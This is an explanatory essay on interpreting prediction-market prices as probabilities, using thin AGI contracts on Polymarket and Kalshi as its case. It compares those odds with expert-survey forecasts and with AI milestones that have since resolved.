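A contract's price settles where people want equal numbers of Yes and No shares, so it depends on how much each person bets as well as on what they believe, and isn't a simple average of their beliefs. According to Angelini, a price would equal the probability exactly if traders were indifferent to risk, shared the same starting beliefs and competed freely, in a market with no fees and plenty of offers. People trade on AGI largely because they disagree about it, so at least one of these conditions, shared starting beliefs, fails.

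### What a price reveals when traders bet everything

Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what a price shows about the beliefs of traders who disagree. His model has many traders who care only about expected profit and whose budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader bets her whole budget on Yes if she thinks the event's probability is above the price, and on No if she thinks it is below.

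Suppose everyone has $1 and a share *s* of the crowd buys Yes at a price of *p* dollars. A dollar buys 1/*p* Yes shares or 1/(1 − *p*) No shares. Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so

*s* ÷ *p* = (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *p*), which gives *s* = *p*.

At a price of 13 cents, 13% of the traders think the chance is above 13%, and the other 87% think it is lower. The price doesn't show how much higher or lower their estimates are.

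The average belief is lowest if the 87% are sure the event won't happen and the 13% put its probability just above the price. It is then 0.13 × 0.13, or *p*². It is highest if the 87% put the probability just below the price and the 13% are sure the event will happen. It is then 0.87 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 1, or 2*p* − *p*².

| Price | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief |
|---|---|---|
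| 13 cents | 2% | 24% |
| 45 cents | 20% | 70% |

Both extremes require a very unusual distribution of beliefs among traders. In a less extreme hypothetical case, the beliefs of 87% of traders are spread evenly between 0 and 13%, and those of the other 13% are spread evenly between 13% and 40%. The average belief is then about 9%, so a 13-cent price overstates it by about 4 points.

Traders may also change their minds when they see the price. Manski shows that the price stays the same as long as nobody's belief crosses it. A trader whose belief rises from 5% to 10% when the price is 13 cents still buys No.

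### What changes when traders bet less

Few people would bet everything they have on a small edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, assume instead that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that halving their money hurts as much as doubling it helps. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the chance is *q* then buys

*w* × (*q* − *p*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*))

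A trader who maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth buys Yes shares if they think the chance is higher than the price implies, and No shares if they think it is lower. For example, such a trader with $1,000 who believes the chance is 20% would buy about 619 Yes shares at 13 cents each, for $80.

The size of the bet is proportional to the gap between belief and price. For the Yes and No bets to balance, the sum of *w* × (*q* − *p*) over all traders must be zero, so

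*p* = (sum of *w* × *q*) ÷ (sum of *w*).

This is the average belief weighted by each trader's wealth. Suppose nine traders with $1,000 each believe the chance is 30%, and one with $9,000 believes it is 10%. The price is 20 cents, although the unweighted average of their beliefs is 28%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting by wealth may improve a forecast, because people who have judged well in the past tend to have more money. This argument is weaker for AGI contracts, since hardly anyone has grown rich by forecasting AGI.

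Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, proved the same result independently and examined other attitudes to risk. If beliefs are symmetrical around their average, traders who are much bolder than those with logarithmic utility push the price towards 50 cents, and more cautious traders push it away from 50 cents. A 13-cent price would therefore be higher than the average belief of the bolder traders and lower than that of the more cautious ones.

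Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's case the worst one. When they modelled beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was usually within a point of the average. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled expected him to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several kinds of trader and several distributions of beliefs, and every combination that matched both the price and the poll put the average belief between 54% and 59%. Manski's formula alone would allow anything from 30% to 80%.

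They add that prices may be less reliable near $0 or $1, when beliefs are very spread out, or when something limits trading. All three conditions apply to some degree to a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI within a year.

| | Manski assumes | Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume | In a market with few traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of bets | Everyone bets a whole budget | Bets grow with wealth and with the gap between belief and price | Many people bet a few dollars, however much they own |
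| Wealth and belief | Unrelated | Unrelated in the basic model; otherwise richer traders' beliefs count for more | One rich trader can outweigh the rest |
| Effect of one order on the price | None | None | A modest order can use up the best offers |
| Other reasons to trade | None | None in the main model | Some people trade for fun or to protect themselves |

Both results also assume that everyone can trade as much as they want at a single price. Under the logarithmic formula, someone with $50,000 who believes the chance is 20% would want about 31,000 Yes shares at 13 cents, for roughly $4,000. In June, the standing offers on both sides of Polymarket's 2026 OpenAI contract totaled $9,139, so she would run out of shares near 13 cents long before she had as many as she wanted. If she decides the contract isn't worth the trouble, the price won't reflect her belief at all.

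### Bets that work as insurance

Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet. This is unrealistic for AI, because many people who follow it closely work in the industry or own shares in it. They may hedge with a contract that pays when something else they depend on goes badly. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (Jerfy, 2026) gives the example of a Bitcoin owner who bets that its price will fall below some level.

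Imagine a programmer who thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI this year. Counting her savings and future pay, she expects to have $100,000 if it doesn't and $60,000 if it does, because she would lose work. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth more to her when she has less, in proportion to 1/60 against 1/100. The most she would pay for her first Yes share is

(0.10 ÷ 60) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 60 + 0.90 ÷ 100) = 15.6 cents.

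At 13 cents, she would want about 14,900 shares, costing $1,900. She expects to lose 3 cents on each, or about $450 in total, and accepts this loss as the price of insurance.

An investor in AI companies might also put the chance at 10% but expect to have $200,000 after an announcement and $100,000 without one. The same formula gives 5.3 cents, so he would sell Yes at 13 cents. The two could trade at any price between 5.3 and 15.6 cents, although they agree about the probability. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, would also pay less than 10 cents, because she would have little use for the dollar that Yes pays out.

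Hedging probably explains little of today's AGI prices. A bet on an OpenAI announcement is a poor hedge against losing a job, and these markets are still small. The programmer's order alone would be a fifth as large as all the standing offers on Polymarket's contract. Hedging could matter more if these markets grew.

### How often events happen at a given price

A price can be a good forecast without matching the average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) made this point in reply to an early version of Manski's paper, and added that Manski hadn't shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. The test of a forecast is its calibration, or whether events priced at 13 cents happen about 13% of the time.

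Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, time left and trade size, leaving out prices below 5 cents or above 95. If *p* is the price and *P* is how often the event happened, the equation for each group is

ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

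Prices are perfectly calibrated if *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. When *a* is close to 0, a slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. For political contracts between two days and a week from their end, the slope was 1.83. With *a* at 0, an event priced at 70 cents would happen about 83% of the time.

The table gives Le's Kalshi slopes for two lengths of time before the market ends. The last column applies the long-range slope to a price of 13 cents, again with *a* set to 0.

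| Subject | Slope 24 to 48 hours before | Slope more than a month before | What 13 cents would mean more than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 4% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 | 4% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | 7% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.36 | 7% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | 9% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 14% |

Except in entertainment, prices more than a month ahead were too close to 50 cents. Political prices were the least well calibrated overall, and they were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket. Le suggests that traders with strong, opposing convictions may keep political prices from moving far enough. Weather prices were too far from 50 cents in the last two days, perhaps because traders overreacted to forecasts.

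In Kalshi's political markets, large trades were further off than small ones. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Le found no clear difference by trade size in other subjects, and the difference in Polymarket's political markets was too uncertain to rely on.

None of Le's categories covers science or technology. Le put Polymarket's technology launches in "Other", which held 42.5% of the platform's markets, and didn't analyse that group. Borrowing a slope from another subject is risky. When Le left out one subject and predicted its slopes from the rest, the predictions were poor, and about half of the variation between the 216 groups may be statistical noise. Depending on which subject AI resembles, a 13-cent AGI contract could imply a probability anywhere from 4% to 14%. At 45 cents, the same slopes give a narrower range of 41%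 to 45%.

### Why long shots tend to cost too much

Horse-racing bettors have long overpaid for bets on longshots and underpaid for bets on favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, and a slope above 1 in Le's equation is one sign of it.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found the bias in prices from the last ten days of trading in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of shares priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average, after fees. The error in probability is much smaller than that loss suggests. For example, a 5-cent share that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only 2 points, but its buyers lose 40% on average. At 13 cents, the paper's fitted line gives Yes an 11.7% chance, so the price is 1.3 points too high.

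Traders who accepted someone else's offer lost 31% on average, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 10%. These averages count every purchase equally, so the many losing bets on long shots strongly affect them.

The nearest evidence on AI comes from the technology markets in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data. Shares bought there below 10 cents lost 21% when the 3,647 contracts were weighted equally, and 19% when they were weighted by money spent. The second figure is uncertain enough that the true result could be a small gain. Few of those contracts can have been about AGI, and most AGI contracts cost a little more than 10 cents. But across all subjects, losses were largest for shares at 20 to 25 cents, so the bias may also affect a price of 13 cents.

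The time left before a market resolves also matters. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that traders overpaid for unlikely temperatures mainly when the day in question was some way off. In the last twelve hours, they overpaid for the favourites instead, and by much more.

Part of the problem may be that traders prefer to bet on Yes. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly settle as No. Markets on an AGI announcement look like this type, since Yes is the exciting answer and has been wrong so far.

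Researchers haven't settled on a single cause of the bias. In Manski's and Gjerstad's models, traders who bet boldly produce it even if their average belief is correct. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the Kalshi pattern by assuming modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances. The cost of locking up money can also keep long shots overpriced when they won't resolve for a long time.

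Most of this evidence suggests that 13 cents overstates the chance of an AGI announcement. The error would be about 1 point based on Bürgi and colleagues' line, and 9 points based on Le's long-range slope for politics. The 1-point estimate comes from Kalshi prices in the last ten days of trading, so if AI markets behave like political ones, the 9-point estimate may be a better guide to a contract with months to run.

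### How little money sets an AGI price

By mid-June 2026, about 500 people had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's 2026 OpenAI contract, while Struct listed $1.82 million for a market on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June. One of Kalshi's any-company AGI contracts had an open interest of less than 1,000 in mid-2026, so the winners would collect less than $1,000 in total.

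The latest 25 entries in Struct's list of trades on the OpenAI contract covered about six days and totaled less than $280, even counting both sides of some trades. Two accounts appeared in 14 of the 25. One sold Yes at 13 cents every time, and the other sold No at 88 cents, which is equivalent to buying Yes at 12. The price that week therefore largely reflected the terms two traders were offering, rather than the average belief of a broader group.

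Many prediction markets are smaller still. The median contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data had drawn $8,982, but many of those markets were open for only a day and were about things like the next day's temperature. Unlike people who bet on AGI, traders in such markets can learn from frequent results.

An order book shows how much it would cost to move a price. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce part of one from May 2025 for a Kalshi contract on US inflation, in which sellers were offering $33.60 worth of Yes shares at 32 cents and $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Spending $34 would have raised the lowest ask by a cent, but raising it by ten cents would have taken at least $3,370.

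For the OpenAI contract, Struct gives only the $9,139 total. Suppose half of that, about $4,570, was offers to sell Yes. If sellers had spread those offers evenly over every price from 13 to 99 cents, a buyer could raise the price from 13 to 23 cents for about $530. If sellers had placed half of the $4,570 within those ten cents, the cost would be about $2,300. The cost could hardly exceed $9,139 unless new sellers arrived.

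The buyer can expect to get most of that money back through the shares. At an average of 18 cents, $2,300 buys about 12,800 shares. If the true chance is 13%, they are worth $1,660 on average, so making an AGI announcement look almost twice as likely would cost the buyer only about $640 on average.

Low volume seems to reduce accuracy in some markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model in state and Senate races, but that accuracy was lower in its markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and had little trading. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, the favourite-longshot bias was strongest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but it didn't shrink steadily as volume rose.

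Other traders can profit by undoing an artificial rise. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) includes a model in which traders' beliefs are spread evenly and the price is steady at 50 cents. When an outsider buys enough Yes shares to raise it to 55, some traders sell Yes or buy No, and the price starts to fall back. This correction depends on people watching the market and having money ready. In a contract where less than $280 changes hands in six days, an artificial price could last long enough for a journalist to quote it.

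## Market odds compared with the forecasts of AI experts

Nobody seems to have published a count of who trades AI contracts, and outsiders can identify very few of the traders as experts. Yet news stories often quote AGI odds as if they showed what people who understand AI expect. When The Information collected AGI odds in late 2025, it described the bettors as people who "in theory" follow AI closely.

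The people who know most about upcoming models are the least free to bet because of bans on trading with confidential information. If OpenAI's researchers obey these bans, the odds on OpenAI don't reflect their opinions. University researchers may trade, but they have little reason to study contracts with so little money in them.

Some traders are computer programs. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a meeting with a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting tournament. Market odds on AGI may therefore partly reflect language models' forecasts.

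Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so they aren't a representative sample of experts either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that those who forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI. They may be better informed than other people, or just more inclined to expect AGI soon.

### Accuracy and expert opinion

A market can be accurate without measuring what experts believe. Suppose a hundred AI researchers give a model release this month a 20% chance on average, but two traders have found a draft of the launch page and push the price to 95 cents. If the release happens, the market price will have been the better forecast, but a poor estimate of what the researchers expected.

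A survey can accurately record what experts believe and still give a wrong forecast, because the experts can be wrong. Their answers also depend on the wording of the questions.

### How wording changes experts' answers

The largest demonstration comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a survey by the research project AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences when machines would outperform people.

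One version of the question was about when unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50% in this survey and two earlier ones.

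| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. If market odds contradicted each other like this, traders could profit by correcting them, but a survey has no similar way to correct inconsistent answers.

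Some of the gap may come from other differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away.

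Grace and colleagues also tested a smaller change. They gave half the researchers fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability by each date. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

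Like the second version, most prediction market contracts set a deadline and have traders supply the odds. If traders think as these researchers did, the same people would seem more sceptical about AGI in a contract with a deadline than in a market on the year it arrives. The chance of a profit might shrink the effect, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI contracts.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers and pooled the questions on tasks and occupations. The combined forecast was a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That range summarises the answers more fairly than 2047 alone, though it also depends on how the analyst fits and averages the curves.

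### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, started a monthly survey in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel of 339 experts. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

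The 277 experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Their average answer is therefore not the view of people who build AI models, although economists and policy researchers may know more about how quickly companies will use them.

The expert survey also had a framing problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched actual progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

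The probability that progress will be rapid is different from the share of experts expected to call it rapid. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Readers pointed out in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* that it had confused the two, and the institute corrected both the post and the report.

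### The panel's forecast for AGI

The panel's AGI forecast comes from the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
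- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

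The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall forecast:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

Based on these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

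A footnote to the same results describes AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations that the main definition includes.

### AGI forecasts side by side

Other recent forecasts are for much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather do its research with its AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They changed their forecasts after METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

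In Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*, traders bet on a capability instead of an announcement. To qualify, a system must perform at expert level in at least five fields, learn new tasks with little instruction and carry out projects lasting several days. It must also either be widely recognized as AGI or meet OpenAI's definition.

| Forecast | Result | How the question differs |
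|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Most of the panel must agree that AGI exists; covers all non-physical occupations and limits the cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, same survey | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Same question as the experts |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Covers AI research only; assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
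| Metaculus, weakly general AI, second half of 2026 | Median September 2027 | One system must pass four fairly narrow tests |
| Metaculus, general AI, second half of 2026 | Median November 2030 | One system must pass four harder tests, including assembling a model car |
| Manifold, AGI by 2030, 2026 | 50% before 2030 | Several abilities at once; bets refunded if the outcome is unclear |
| Kalshi, any company, 18 September 2026 | 77% before 2031 | A company only has to announce AGI |
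| Polymarket, OpenAI, June 2026 | 11.5% to 13% by the end of 2026 | Only OpenAI counts, and only an announcement |

Only the forecasts in the first two rows are worded closely enough to compare directly. The 50% on Manifold is weak evidence of what anyone believed, because only ten people had traded and it may just be the market's starting price.

The largest apparent conflict is between Kalshi's traders, who expect AGI by the end of 2030, and the panel, which expects it around 2050. One person could agree with both. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, will exist by the end of 2030, and is sure that a company would announce it. She could still accept Kalshi's 77% if she thought there was a 76% chance of a company announcing AGI without having built it:

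0.05 + 0.95 × 0.76 = 0.77.

That belief isn't absurd after Nvidia's and OpenAI's statements in 2026. Given how much Kalshi's price swung that week, few people may have agreed with the 77%.

Comparing forecasts made years apart can be misleading even when they use the same definition. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. Metaculus's latest median is much earlier. In early 2026, its median for general AI was July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). Much of the difference could come from AI progress in the four years between the forecasts.

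### The same question in a survey and a market

The Manifold market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* copies one of the expert panel's questions almost word for word. Both are about the share of American work hours that people will spend using generative AI, not about AGI. The market's outcome depends on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar one.

The experts forecast a share of 8% for 2027. Manifold's traders gave a 14% chance to a share below 5%, a 38% chance to 5% to 10%, a 21% chance to 10% to 15%, and the rest to higher shares. Their median was just under 10%, so the two groups roughly agreed.

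The market's odds weren't independent of the experts' forecasts, though. The market's page prints those forecasts beneath the question, and some of the 15 traders may have started from them. By October 2026, the figure for 2025 was also known to be 5.7%, higher than the 4% the experts had predicted. The 14% chance that traders gave to a figure below 5% in 2027 therefore looks too high, perhaps because listing options can pull their odds towards equal shares.

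### Who did better on milestones that have resolved

Forecasters recorded predictions for each of the following milestones before AI reached them.

| Question | Earlier forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| In what year will AI win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | In 2022, superforecasters gave 2.3% and AI experts 8.6% to AI doing so by 2025 | AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
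| Will AI "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027? | In August–September 2025, the panel's experts gave 10% | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| How long are the software tasks that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026? | In April–May 2026, experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5 | METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
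| Will any AI match the human baseline on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in 2026? | In May 2026, Manifold's traders gave 16% | GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the 2022 predictions from a tournament with 169 participants. AI experts gave the result almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, but both groups thought it very unlikely. The tournament results include no market odds for the event, so they can't show whether traders would have predicted it.

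Wording could have caused a dispute here too. The tournament's chart is about AI winning a gold medal, while the systems reached the standard for one. The institute counted this, but a stricter rule might have required an official medal. The distinction mattered less a year later, because several AI systems got perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad problems (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

The tournament also had three questions about test scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result AI achieved, and superforecasters had given 9.3%. For MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the probabilities were 25% and 7.2%, and for QuALITY, a reading test, they were 43.5% and 20.1%. Across these three questions and the Olympiad question, the experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

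Experts therefore did better on AI, but their four results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. All four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so someone who misjudged that would probably be wrong on every one. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

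Later forecasts were often too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of results with predictions, including his own as a member of the expert panel. In August 2025 he was more optimistic than most panelists and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

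Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and AI experts fell in between. What the leaders predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a separate survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was too low on AI companies' revenue but about right on test scores.

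Experts were even further off on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and announced the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind until about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, less than two years after the survey. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

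The panel's 10% for 2027 is harder to judge because some experts took into account the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Many panelists with low forecasts argued that this delay made 2027 nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. If the panel's question resolves only after the prize body accepts the proof, their low forecasts could be correct even if AI finds a proof by 2027.

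In the ARC-AGI-3 market, traders made the same kind of error as experts, but this was a single play-money market whose scoring rules changed partway through. There seems to be no set of resolved AI milestones on which real-money traders and a panel of experts answered the same questions at the same time. Without one, nobody can tell from AI milestones alone which group forecasts better.

### The case for market odds

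A trader with a better forecast can make money from it. If the 2.3% forecast for an Olympiad gold by 2025 had been a market price, someone who believed the experts' 8.6% could have expected to almost quadruple her stake, before fees and the cost of waiting. Her purchases would also have raised the price. In a survey, her answer would have counted the same as any other, however confident she was.

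Market odds also change between surveys. The panel made its AGI forecasts before GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes solution, so a reader in December 2026 can't tell from them how either changed experts' minds. Traders could respond to both within minutes, at least in markets where enough of them were active.

The speed at which markets update matters most for events that are weeks away. METR's figure for software tasks was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April and had doubled before the survey closed on 11 May, so a forecast made on the first day was out of date by the last. In a busy market, traders would have had a reason to correct the price straight away, and someone who knew that a stronger model was coming might have moved it even earlier.

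### The case for expert surveys

A survey can follow the same people over time, but when the price in an AGI market rises, existing traders may have changed their minds or new ones may have arrived. The institute asked how large an impact AI would have by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and asked again nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New participants can't explain these increases, because the comparison excludes them.

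*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that repeated surveys may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. But it also lists framing, anchoring on a suggested number, and the choice of respondents as problems for expert surveys. Asking the same people a biased question again doesn't remove the bias, since they may give the same biased answer.

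Surveys can also ask what AI will be able to do without waiting for a company to announce it. A panelist can give a forecast for 2065 without tying up money for decades. But nobody will know for a long time whether she was right, so she has less reason to think hard about her forecast than a trader whose bet ends next month.

Respondents can also explain their forecasts, and in the panel's first three surveys, experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words doing so. On the Millennium question, some optimists cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, published the solution to that problem.

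Some pessimists thought AI lacked the creativity to develop new mathematical ideas, while others only doubted that the prize process would be quick enough. Only the first group has to rethink what AI can do after September 2026. A market price of 10 cents would have combined both views, and a reader couldn't have separated them.
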